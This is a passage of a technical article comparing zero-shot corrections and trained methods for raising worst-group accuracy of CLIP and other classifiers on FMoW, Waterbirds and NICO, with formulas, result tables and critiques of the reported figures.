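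Here $N_q(h)$ is the set of nearest references, and $d_q$ is the distance from an embedding to its $q$-th nearest reference. A value of 1 means the image is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. If the image's distance is 0.66 and each neighbour's is 0.60, the value is 1.1.

DAT divides the similarity for each group by a power of this measure:

$$\tilde s_{k,a}=\frac{\langle h,w_{k,a}\rangle}{(D_{k,a}(h)+\varepsilon)^\gamma},$$

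where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. It also averages the $M$ corrected scores for each class with the score of the plain class prompt:

$$\tilde s_{k,\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{M+1}\left(\sum_a\tilde s_{k,a}+\langle h,w_k\rangle\right).$$

Each class then gets the higher of its best group score and its average, and the highest-scoring class wins:

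$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\ \max\left\{\max_a\tilde s_{k,a},\ \tilde s_{k,\text{avg}}\right\}.$$

On FMoW, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use $n=50$, $q=30$ and $\gamma=10$. With such a high power, small differences in $D$ have a large effect. A $D$ of 1.1 divides the similarity by about 2.6, and a $D$ that is 0.4% higher cancels a 4% advantage in similarity. The prediction therefore depends heavily on which class's reference images lie closest, much as in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

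Their theoretical argument links $D$ to the density of each group, meaning how common embeddings like this one are in that group. They assume that $\log D$ rises linearly as the log-density falls, apart from a limited error. The corrected score then combines text similarity with the group's log-density. If all groups are equally common, the best possible rule is to choose the group with the highest density, and DAT makes the same choice when differences in density outweigh the text similarity and the error.

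A group with fewer than $n$ references gets $D=\infty$, so its corrected score is zero. The class can still be predicted through another attribute value or through its average score. If the class has too few references in every region, only the plain prompt contributes to that average, so with five regions the average is one sixth of the plain prompt's original score.

In the invented example, suppose there are too few images of African schools. The score for "school over Africa" drops from 0.28 to zero, so the score for "school" comes from European schools instead. If $D$ is 1.05 for European schools and 1.02 for African houses, their scores are $0.22/1.05^{10}=0.135$ and $0.27/1.02^{10}=0.221$, and the model predicts "house". With enough images of African schools and a $D$ of 1 for that group, the model would have predicted "school" with a score of 0.28. Many African groups in FMoW-WILDS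 are this small.

DAT doesn't need the attribute label of the image it classifies, because it tries every attribute value. But it does need class and attribute labels for its reference images, of which there are up to 15,500 (50 for each of 310 groups). Hasanebrahimi and colleagues still call the method zero-shot because the references never change the model's weights. They note that TIE also uses images from the training split, but TIE uses no class labels.

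Like TIE*, DAT* infers the attribute of each reference image from the attribute prompts. The other steps are unchanged. It still sorts the references by their true class, so it needs class labels but not attribute labels.

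## Judging zero-shot corrections on 62 classes

Almost all of these corrections raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but few raise it much on FMoW, where the groups are the five regions. Lu and colleagues tested seven of them on FMoW with CLIP ViT-L/14, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues added DAT and DAT*.

| Method | Worst region | Average | Gap | Change in worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
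| Group Prompt | 8.75% | 14.69% | 5.94 | −9.31 |
| RoboShot | 10.88% | 19.79% | 8.91 | −7.18 |
| Ideal words | 11.14% | 20.21% | 9.07 | −6.92 |
| PerceptionCLIP | 12.61% | 17.70% | 5.09 | −5.45 |
| No correction | 18.06% | 26.02% | 7.96 | – |
| DAT* | 18.63% | 29.56% | 10.93 | +0.57 |
| Orth-Cali | 19.45% | 26.11% | 6.66 | +1.39 |
| TIE* | 19.84% | 26.65% | 6.81 | +1.78 |
| TIE | 20.19% | 26.62% | 6.43 | +2.13 |
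| DAT | 27.75% | 31.19% | 3.44 | +9.69 |

Four of the nine corrections make the worst region worse, and four improve it by about two points or less. The ninth, DAT, improves it a lot but uses thousands of labelled images. The tables in both papers lack confidence intervals. In a region with 2,600 test images, a score near 19% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or more if several images show the same site. The smallest gains could be due to chance, and checking this would require a paired test on the saved predictions.

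It is also unclear which region scored lowest. A score of 18.06% is impossible on Africa's 2,593 images in the official later test set, because 468 correct answers give 18.05% and 469 give 18.09%. The scores for TIE and DAT don't fit either, and none of the three fits Oceania's 666 images. Either a larger region scored lowest, which would be unusual, or the papers used different test images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues date the validation images to 2016–2017, whereas *Accuracy on the Line* dates the official later validation set to 2013–2016. These scores are best compared with one another, not with results from the official split.

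### The same corrections on Waterbirds

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three CLIP models, using Lu and colleagues' figures for every method except DAT and DAT*.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.37% | 31.93% | 35.36% |
| Group Prompt | 43.46% | 10.44% | 49.84% |
| RoboShot | 54.41% | 45.17% | 26.61% |
| Ideal words | 60.28% | 64.17% | 39.09% |
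| PerceptionCLIP | 59.78% | 54.12% | 48.21% |
| Orth-Cali | 54.99% | 58.56% | 64.80% |
| TIE* | 61.24% | 61.60% | 34.11% |
| TIE | 71.35% | 78.82% | 52.96% |
| DAT* | 64.02% | 79.75% | 63.71% |
| DAT | 75.08% | 83.33% | 75.08% |

With ViT-L/14, TIE gains 47 points on Waterbirds and two on FMoW. Its Waterbirds gain is smaller with the other two backbones, at 30 points with ViT-B/32 and 18 with ResNet-50. A gain on Waterbirds doesn't predict whether a method will gain or lose on FMoW. Ideal words, PerceptionCLIP and RoboShot gain 32, 22 and 13 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, but all three lose between five and seven points on FMoW.

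Some of the FMoW losses may come from the prompt wording. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, PerceptionCLIP scored from 23.37% to 59.78% depending on how the prompt described the background. The FMoW comparison uses a single wording, "A satellite image of a/an" followed by the class, with "over Africa" or another region for the attribute. A different wording could well change how the methods rank.

### Why the gains are so small

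There are several possible explanations, and the evidence for them varies.

| Explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| A low average leaves little room for improvement | Shown by arithmetic |
| TIE can't add class information | Shown by algebra, but its share of the problem is inferred |
| The model guesses the region wrongly | Shown to cost TIE* little; the reason for DAT*'s larger loss is inferred |
| Region says little about class | Inferred |
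| Edited prompts lose class information | The fall in average accuracy is shown, the cause inferred |

The worst region can't score above the average, so a correction that leaves the average at 26.02% can raise the worst region's accuracy by at most 7.96 points. (The four "Other" images in the official test set are too few to matter.) On Waterbirds, the same model's worst group could gain up to 51.79 points.

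This accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between the two benchmarks. TIE's gain equals 91% of the original gap on Waterbirds and 27% on FMoW. If it had also equaled 91% on FMoW, the gain there would have been about seven points instead of two.

A better starting model raises the limit on what a zero-shot correction can achieve. Hachnochi and colleagues report an average accuracy of 41.3% on FMoW for uncorrected SigLIP 2, ten points above DAT's average, although the test images may differ.

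**The same offsets for every image.** TIE subtracts one fixed vector from all images of a region. Write $s_k$ for the uncorrected score of class $k$, $w_k$ for its prompt embedding, $v_r$ for the embedding of the prompt for region $r$ and $\lambda_r$ for the scale. The corrected scores $\tilde s$ of two classes $j$ and $k$ then differ by

$$\tilde s_j-\tilde s_k=(s_j-s_k)-\lambda_r\langle v_r,\,w_j-w_k\rangle.$$

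The last term is the same for every image in the region. TIE therefore moves the boundary between two classes, but it can't change which images look more like class $j$ than others do. If a school and a house in Africa have identical scores for all 62 classes, they get the same prediction whatever the offsets are.

The offsets act like a new set of assumed class frequencies for each region. CLIP turns scores into probabilities by multiplying them by a constant, usually about 100, and exponentiating, so lowering "house" by 0.018 relative to "school" multiplies the odds of "school" over "house" by $e^{1.8}$, or about six. This helps if the model predicts "house" too often in the region. But TIE derives its offsets from the similarity between prompts and doesn't account for how often the model predicts each class or how common the class really is.

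An invented example shows both outcomes. In the last section, TIE lowered the score for "school" by 0.108 and the score for "house" by 0.126 in Africa, a shift of 0.018 in favour of "school". Suppose it makes the same shift on two sets of 100 African images. The middle columns show the number of images, grouped by the lead of "school" over "house" before correction.

| Images | Lead −0.030 | Lead −0.010 | Lead +0.010 | Correct before | Correct after |
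|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, schools | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Set 1, houses | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Set 2, schools | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Set 2, houses | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 of 80 | 50 of 80 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 95% in the first set and falls from 90% to 70% in the second. Both sets contain schools and houses with a lead of exactly −0.010, so no offset can separate those schools from those houses.

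In the second set, the mean of the two class accuracies rises from 75% to 81%. The theorem behind TIE gives every class-attribute group equal weight, so the correction can work as designed and still lower accuracy in a region where one class dominates. Something similar could happen with FMoW's class "impoverished settlement". If its prompt is closer to "over Africa" than most class prompts are, TIE penalises the class on African images, including those that show impoverished settlements.

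An evaluator can measure how much this limit matters by fitting the best 62 offsets for each region on labelled validation images. Translating the embeddings only adds offsets to the class scores, so the accuracy with the fitted offsets estimates the most that a method like TIE could achieve. Neither paper reports this test.

Information missing from the class scores may still be present in the image embedding, which has 768 coordinates in ViT-L/14. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) gives a clear example from Living-17, a set of animal classes where the groups are subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas within apes. Zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 got 6.0% accuracy on the worst subclass, while a linear classifier trained on the same frozen embeddings got 53.3%, so the embeddings contained information that the prompts failed to extract. It is an open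 question whether this holds for satellite images of the worst region.

TIE* guesses each image's region, which lowers worst-region accuracy on FMoW by only 0.35 points compared with using the true region. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, guessing the background lowers worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Wrong guesses therefore can't explain why TIE* gains so little on FMoW. The guesses may be accurate, or the offsets may be so similar between regions that a wrong guess rarely changes the predicted class.

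Guessing hurts DAT much more. Its worst-region accuracy falls from 27.75% to 18.63% when it infers the regions of its reference images, while its average accuracy falls by less than two points. Yet on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy stayed between 80% and 84% when Hasanebrahimi and colleagues deliberately put up to 15% of the reference images in the wrong group. Wrong guesses may do more harm on FMoW because they also change which class-region groups have the 50 images that DAT requires.

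**Region as a weak predictor of class.** Removing a shortcut helps only if the model uses it. Background nearly determines the class in the Waterbirds training set, but knowing an image's region still leaves many classes possible. Koh and colleagues also note that regional differences in their trained classifier appeared only when they tested it on later images. If relying on region were the main problem, one would expect it to harm predictions on older African images too.

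That evidence comes from a classifier trained on FMoW, so it applies to CLIP only indirectly. Testing uncorrected CLIP on both the older and the later images would help. CLIP wasn't trained specifically on either period, so a large drop in its accuracy on African images from the older period to the later one would suggest that the later images are harder or have a different class mix.

Every method that lowered worst-region accuracy also lowered average accuracy, by 5.8 to 11.3 points, so the damage extends well beyond one region. These methods may be losing class information when they edit the prompts or the image. Group Prompt, Ideal words and PerceptionCLIP all put region names into the class prompts, which may make the 62 prompts more alike or shift attention from the building to the place. RoboShot does not change the prompts, but the directions it removes from the image may contain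 class information.

Orth-Cali also edits the class embeddings, but its average accuracy barely changes, so editing text embeddings isn't harmful in itself. To test whether region names cause the drop in accuracy, an evaluator could replace them with random characters, as An and colleagues did on ImageNet. If accuracy fell just as much, the extra text would be the cause, not the mention of a region.

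### When a smaller gap means a worse model

On FMoW, PerceptionCLIP lowers average and worst-region accuracy by 8.32 and 5.45 points, respectively, relative to uncorrected CLIP. The gap between them shrinks from 7.96 points to 5.09, the second-smallest in the table, only because the average falls further than the worst region does.

Worst-group accuracy equals the average minus the gap, so a change in it has two parts:

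| Method | From the average | From the gap | Change in worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionCLIP | −8.32 | +2.87 | −5.45 |
| TIE | +0.60 | +1.53 | +2.13 |
| DAT* | +3.54 | −2.97 | +0.57 |
| DAT | +5.17 | +4.52 | +9.69 |

A result on Waterbirds is even starker. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. With ResNet-50, whitening cut the gap from 45.28 points to 1.54, but it also lowered average accuracy from 80.64% to 53.07%, barely better than random guessing.

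Ye and colleagues report the harmonic mean of average and worst-group accuracy in their tests of SAGE:

$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\times\text{WGA}\times\text{Avg}}{\text{WGA}+\text{Avg}}.$$

On FMoW, the harmonic mean is 21.3% for uncorrected CLIP, 14.7% for PerceptionCLIP and 29.4% for DAT, so PerceptionCLIP scores lowest of the three despite its small gap. The harmonic mean is a useful addition to worst-group accuracy but a poor replacement for it, because a high average can still offset a weak worst group. DAT* and TIE have almost the same harmonic mean, 22.9% and 23.0%, although TIE is 1.6 points more accurate in the worst region.

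### How many labels DAT uses

DAT has the best scores on FMoW, but it uses far more information than the other methods. Fifty references for each class-region group would total 15,500 labelled images. The true number must be lower, because Africa has only about 1,600 training images, enough for 50 in at most 32 of its 62 classes, and Oceania has about as few. That limits the total to roughly 12,500, or 16% of the training set.

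Choosing these images may require many more labels. DAT selects them to match the average of all available images in the group, so it needs the class and region of every image in that pool. If the pool is the whole training split, the budget is 76,863 labelled images. The number of neighbours, the number of references and the strength of the correction vary by dataset, and the budget should also include any labelled images used to set them.

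With that many labels, much simpler methods are possible. A nearest-neighbour classifier would give each test image the most common class among the references most similar to it. A linear classifier would learn one weight vector per class from the same references. Both methods leave CLIP unchanged, but neither paper reports results for them on FMoW.

The closest evidence comes from Waterbirds, where Hasanebrahimi and colleagues replaced DAT's density measure with the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference and kept the rest of the method. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 71.49% for $k=10$, compared with 75.08% for full DAT and 41.37% with no correction. The distance measure achieved about nine-tenths of full DAT's gain, but accuracy fell to 61.06% with $k=40$. This variant still uses the text prompts, so it isn't a pure nearest-neighbour classifier, but the results suggest that the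 labelled references matter more than the particular density formula.

A linear classifier's performance is harder to predict. Zhang and Ré compared one with zero-shot classification and with an adapter, a small two-layer network that transforms frozen embeddings. All three used CLIP ResNet-50. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
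| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 11.9% | 36.1% |
| Living-17 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1% | 51.3% | 68.8% |

CIFAR-10.02 has photographs of ten classes from two sources, and each group is one class from one source. The linear classifier helped on CIFAR-10.02 and Living-17 but was very harmful on Waterbirds and CelebA, where some groups are rare and the attribute is closely tied to the class. Like Waterbirds and CelebA, FMoW has some very small groups, those from Africa, but its attribute, region, is less closely tied to the class. Drawing equal numbers of references from each group would remove some of the imbalance, though not for groups with fewer than 50 images.

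Koh and colleagues' classifier, trained in the ordinary way on the full FMoW-WILDS training set, scored 32.3% in the worst region and 53.0% on average. DAT is about five points behind in the worst region and 22 points behind on average. The comparison is rough, because the test images may differ and Koh and colleagues trained a whole network. Still, for anyone who has the labels, training on them is worth trying before settling for DAT. A fair test of DAT would compare it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a linear classifier and an adapter, all given the same references and tuned on the same validation images.

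Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend the name "zero-shot" on two grounds. First, they define zero-shot learning as classifying classes that the model did not see in training, and CLIP never trains on the reference images. Second, they argue that earlier methods also use extra data. TIE uses training images, PerceptionCLIP can use large-scale image retrieval and a language model to describe attributes, and one variant of RoboShot learns a projection from unlabelled training images and a small labelled validation set.

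The first argument is too broad, because it would also count a nearest-neighbour classifier with a million labelled images as zero-shot, as long as the embeddings stayed frozen. The second is a fair criticism of loose usage, but TIE needs no class labels, and only a variant of RoboShot uses the labelled validation set. "Training-free" would describe DAT better than "zero-shot". DAT* has the same problem, because it still needs class labels. For a user with no class labels, the best result in the FMoW table is TIE's 20.19%, or TIE*'s 19.84% if the regions are also unknown.

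### Baseline figures that differ between the papers

The two papers give identical FMoW scores for every method they share, but some of their Waterbirds scores differ.

| Method and model | Lu and colleagues | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RoboShot, ResNet-50 | 26.61% | 69.60% |
| Orth-Cali, ResNet-50 | 64.80% | 60.84% |
| Ideal words, ResNet-50 | 39.09% | 39.90% |
| Orth-Cali, ViT-L/14 | 58.56% | 58.86% |
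| TIE*, ViT-B/32, alternative background prompt | 67.60% | 61.24% |

Copying errors are the most likely cause. For RoboShot, both papers give a gap of 42.45 points, which matches Lu and colleagues' average accuracy of 69.06% and worst-group accuracy of 26.61%. The later paper's 96.05% and 69.60% would give a gap of 26.45 points. The gaps for Orth-Cali and Ideal words with ResNet-50 also match only the earlier figures. The 61.24% in the last row is TIE*'s score with its standard prompt.

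Three of these differences change where DAT* ranks, but DAT leads with either set of figures. With ResNet-50, DAT* scores 63.71%, which is above Orth-Cali and below RoboShot in the later figures, but just below Orth-Cali and far above RoboShot in the original ones. With the alternative prompt, DAT* scores 64.02% and appears to beat TIE*, but by Lu and colleagues' figure, TIE* is ahead by 3.6 points.

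If Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also copied the matching FMoW figures, then DAT's 7.6-point lead over TIE depends on both teams having used the same test images, prompts and model weights. Rerunning uncorrected CLIP alongside DAT would settle whether they did with little effort.

### NICO, where context is a likelier shortcut

NICO, a smaller predecessor of NICO++, is better suited to methods that remove shortcuts. It has more than 25,000 images of ten kinds of animal and nine kinds of vehicle, each in about ten contexts, such as a dog on grass or a car in snow. Uncorrected CLIP ViT-B/16 already averages above 93% accuracy on every class, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in particular contexts.

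Peng and colleagues tested a correction on NICO that asks what the model would predict if the object were somewhere else. It works on embeddings and needs no new images of the object:

1. Split the image embedding into contributions from small patches of the image. Patches that match a class name count towards an object embedding $o$, and patches that match no class count towards a background embedding $b$.
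2. Subtract the class scores of the background from those of the whole image.
3. Mix the object with $M$ other scenes $s_m$ to get new embeddings $h_m=\alpha o+(1-\alpha)s_m$, and subtract the scores of each added scene.
4. Combine the results.

Write $S_k(h)$ for the score of class $k$ on embedding $h$. With the usual settings, the final score is

$$\tilde s_k=(1-\beta)\left[S_k(h)-S_k(b)\right]+\frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[S_k(h_m)-S_k(s_m)\right].$$

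Typical values are 0.5 to 0.7 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 to 0.8 for $\beta$. To save time, the method runs the third step only for the five highest-scoring classes. It subtracts a different correction for each image, whereas TIE is limited to one set of offsets per context. The other scenes come from a separate collection of photographs, the backgrounds of other test images, or scene descriptions written by a language model.

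On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the three versions raised worst-group accuracy from 52.51% to between 80.84% and 85.67%. The baseline is much higher than Lu and colleagues' 31.93% because Peng and colleagues used 80 prompts per class and weights trained on LAION-2B. Their gain of 28 to 33 points is therefore not directly comparable to TIE's gain of 47. The gains were smaller on UrbanCars, even though its backgrounds are misleading by design. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on images with a mismatched background rose from 32.8% to at most 36.0%.

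For NICO, Peng and colleagues report each class's accuracy in its worst context. These are the four lowest classes for uncorrected ViT-B/16.

| Class | No correction | Scenes from photographs | Scenes from other test images | Scenes from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 69.44% | 69.44% | 75.00% | 72.22% |
| Truck | 72.73% | 81.82% | 79.55% | 79.55% |
| Bus | 73.33% | 91.11% | 91.11% | 91.11% |
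| Cat | 74.51% | 84.97% | 82.35% | 82.35% |

The gains for buses and cats are substantial, but cars remain the lowest class in every column, so worst-group accuracy over all class-context groups rises by only 0, 5.6 or 2.8 points. The car scores equal 25, 27 and 26 correct out of 36. If the worst context has 36 images, the improvement in worst-group accuracy is just one or two more photographs classified correctly. The bus scores are consistent with a rise from 33 to 41 correct out of 45, which is stronger evidence. But with the smaller ViT-B/32, the bus score rose only from 66.67% to 71.11%, or two images out of 45.

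With ViT-B/16, the correction also lowered average accuracy on cars from 93.45% to between 87.86% and 90.66%, while average accuracy on buses rose by almost two points. The method may have moved the boundary between similar vehicles as well as reducing the effect of context. A table of which vehicles the model confuses would show whether it did.

PerceptionCLIP allows a more direct comparison between NICO and FMoW. In Peng and colleagues' tests on NICO with ViT-B/16, naming the context raised the lowest class-context accuracy from 69.44% to 72.22%, and more detailed descriptions raised it to 74.51%, higher than two of the three versions of their own method. On FMoW, naming the region lowered PerceptionCLIP's accuracy by more than five points. The two tests use different models and kinds of group, but the results fit the idea that context misleads CLIP on NICO more than region does on FMoW.

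Zero-shot corrections may still help when there are many classes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks CLIP embeddings down into learned concepts, removes those that seem to describe the background and rebuilds the embeddings from the rest. On iWildCam, which has 182 classes, this raised zero-shot accuracy from 6.23% to 18.8%. But these figures are overall accuracy, which could rise without any improvement at the worst camera. About a third of iWildCam's images are empty, so a model that always predicted "empty" might well beat both scores.

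## Training a model to do better on its worst group

Anyone with labelled images can train a model on them instead of correcting a zero-shot one. Training can change what the model extracts from an image as well as how it scores the classes, so it can go further than edited prompts or fixed offsets. But ordinary training gives small groups no extra weight. It minimises the average loss over all training images, and an image's loss is higher when the model gives its true class less probability. About 2% of the FMoW-WILDS training images are African, so if every region starts with the same loss, halving Africa's lowers the average by only 1%.

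Most remedies give small groups more influence. They need different labels.

| Method | What it trains | Labels it needs for training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The whole network | Class |
| Group balancing | The whole network | Class and group |
| Group DRO | The whole network | Class and group |
| Last-layer retraining | The whole network, then the last layer again | Class, plus class and group for the images used in the second step |
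| Contrastive adapter | A small network on top of frozen embeddings | Class |

Every method also needs labelled validation images for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on those images, even if the method doesn't use group labels in training. In FMoW-WILDS, each image comes with its region and year, so most of the labelling effort goes into the class labels.

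### Group balancing

Balancing makes every group count equally in training by discarding images from the larger groups, drawing images from the smaller groups more often (upsampling), or giving more weight to the loss on the smaller groups (upweighting).

In FMoW-WILDS, Africa and Oceania have about 1,600 training images each, so discarding images until all five regions had equal numbers would leave about 8,000 of the 76,863. Upsampling keeps every image but repeats those from small regions more often. Over 50 passes through the data, the maximum that Koh and colleagues used, ordinary training uses each image 50 times. Sampling the regions equally for the same number of training steps would use each African image about 480 times and each European image about 22 times.

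That repetition can lower worst-group accuracy (WGA). LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes rather than groups and trained for longer than usual. On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA collapsed as training went on with upsampling or upweighting, until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the rare group inside the smaller class, whose examples the model sees most often. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent most of the drop.

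Discarding images avoided the collapse but lowered WGA on Waterbirds. Matching the 1,113 waterbirds means cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.3, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues therefore suggest discarding some examples from the larger class and upsampling the smaller class to make up the remaining difference. This mixture did better than any of the three simple methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, though discarding alone was better on CelebA.

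### Group DRO

Balancing fixes the weights before training, whereas Group DRO adjusts them according to how well each group is doing. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

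Moving all the weight to one group at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift it gradually:

1. Draw a group at random, then an example from that group, and compute the loss $\ell$ on it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on that example, with the size of the update in proportion to $q_g$.

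Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2.0 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After each group has appeared ten times, the weights are in the ratio $e^2:e^1$, or 73% and 27%. In real training, the first group's loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift in weights. The procedure adds less than 5% to training time.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after a wide search over settings. These are the worst-group accuracies.

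| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upsampling to equal groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Balancing achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, where the rare group seems to get too much weight. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the same model as Group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem first. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist. In the paper's toy example, Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

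Group DRO does little to improve WGA when the network can memorise its training set. With default settings on CelebA, Group DRO and ordinary training both fitted nearly every training image in every group, and both had a test WGA of 41.1%. When the training losses are all close to zero, Group DRO has no worst group left to emphasise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting every training image, either by penalising large parameters much more strongly or by ending training early. With the stronger penalty, WGA on CelebA was 86.7% for Group DRO but only 37.8% for ordinary training, so the penalty helped only when combined with Group DRO.

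Small groups still lose more between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues add a margin that depends on $n_g$, the number of training examples in the group:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

With $C=2$, this raised WGA on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With class-region groups on FMoW, the same $C$ would add 2.0 to the loss of a group with one image but only 0.2 to that of a group with 100, so the rarest groups could dominate training no matter how well the model did on them.

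Having many groups also weakens the theoretical guarantee. For convex losses, the upper bound on the error after $T$ steps grows at least in proportion to the number of groups and shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Going from five groups to 310 therefore multiplies the steps needed for the same bound by more than 3,800. Real training may need far fewer steps, because the actual error can be lower than the bound.

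### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the embedding into class scores, so a model can fail on a group even though its embeddings contain the right information. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to find out how often this happens. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

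1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Remove its last layer and compute the embeddings of a separate set of images with class and group labels.
3. Draw equal numbers of these images from every group and fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to their embeddings.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer of an ordinarily trained network raised its WGA from 68.8% to 91.1%. Doing the same to a network trained with Group DRO changed its WGA only slightly, from 90.6% to about 90%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO helps mainly by producing a better last layer, since the embeddings from ordinary training were just as useful.

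Waterbirds makes improving the worst group look easier than it is. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds once it had a new last layer. ImageNet contains many birds, so the network could already recognise them. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns better features. On FMoW, where the images look very different from ImageNet's, training the whole network on the task helped every model they tried.

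### Contrastive adapters on frozen embeddings

The adapters that Zhang and Ré trained transform each frozen embedding by

$$f(u)=W_2^\top\,\sigma(W_1^\top u),$$

where $u$ is the image embedding, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices to be learned, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The adapted embedding is then compared with the class prompts as in zero-shot classification. Ordinary adapter training minimises

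$$-\log\frac{e^{\langle \hat f(u),v_y\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle \hat f(u),v_k\rangle/\tau}},$$

where $\hat f(u)$ is the adapted embedding scaled to length one, $v_k$ is the prompt embedding for class $k$, $y$ is the true class and $\tau$ controls how sharply the model separates the classes.

This loss compares images only with class prompts, so two groups of the same class can remain far apart. Zhang and Ré found that WGA stayed low where this distance stayed large, as on CelebA. Their contrastive version also compares images with one another. For each image, it pulls distant embeddings of the same class closer and pushes nearby embeddings of other classes away. Distant images of one class often belong to different groups, so the method can reduce the distance between groups without group labels in training.

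On nine benchmarks, contrastive adapters raised WGA by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot classification. This required training only 0.1% to 0.3% as many parameters as the original models have. Label errors may be a weakness, since a mislabelled image also lies far from the other images in its supposed class, and training would push it closer to them.

### Trained scores on FMoW-WILDS

The original benchmark paper compared ordinary training with CORAL, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and Group DRO. CORAL penalises differences between groups in the mean and covariance of the embeddings. IRM penalises embeddings for which the best linear classifier differs from group to group. The last row of the table shows Koh and colleagues' experiment with newer training images.

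| Training | Groups used in training | Worst region | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 32.3% | 53.0% |
| CORAL | Years | 31.7% | 50.5% |
| Group DRO | Years | 30.8% | 52.1% |
| IRM | Years | 30.0% | 50.8% |
| Ordinary, with half the images from 2013 onwards | None | 48.6% | 57.4% |

None of the three alternatives beat ordinary training. In the worst region, CORAL scored 0.6 points lower, which is within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.4 points). Group DRO and IRM scored 1.5 and 2.3 points lower, which is more than that variation. For CORAL and IRM, the search over settings also selected the weakest penalty available, the one closest to ordinary training.

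These 2021 results are a weaker test of Group DRO than they appear, because Koh and colleagues used years as the groups. Group DRO therefore minimised the loss on the worst training year, while the benchmark measured accuracy in the worst region. Izmailov and colleagues later used regions as the groups with a ResNet-50, but ordinary training, balancing and Group DRO all scored between 30% and 33% in the worst region.

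Retraining the last layer on region-balanced images then raised all of these scores to between 40% and 43%. ConvNeXt Small, a stronger network pretrained on the large ImageNet-22k collection, reached 50.6%. The top two entries on the public leaderboard at the time had 47.6% and 35.5%.

Last-layer retraining had an advantage unrelated to balance because it used validation images, which are newer than the training images. The validation images officially date from 2013 to 2015, although Izmailov and colleagues describe them as coming from 2016 and 2017, the same years as the test images. Koh and colleagues gained 16 points from newer images without balancing anything, so newer images could account for much of the ten-point gain. Retraining the last layer on the same number of validation images without balancing the regions would test this. If the gain remains, the dates of the images matter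 more than the balance.

Pretraining made a bigger difference than the choice of training method. After last-layer retraining, a ResNet-50 that started from random parameters scored 28% in the worst region, while versions pretrained on ImageNet in various ways scored between 40% and 45%.

Newer methods do not necessarily beat the old baseline. None of the ten trained methods in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) scored as high as Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. The 50.6% from 2022 is a harder result to beat for anyone who can use a strong pretrained network and labelled validation images.

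### Worst-region accuracy follows ordinary accuracy

Since training methods matter so little, *Accuracy on the Line* suggests a simpler reason why some models do better in the worst region, which is that they are more accurate in general. It tested 162 models on FMoW-WILDS and compared their accuracy on held-out images from the training years with their worst-region accuracy on later images. After a standard rescaling of both accuracies, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.984, where 1 would mean that the first accuracy completely determined the second.

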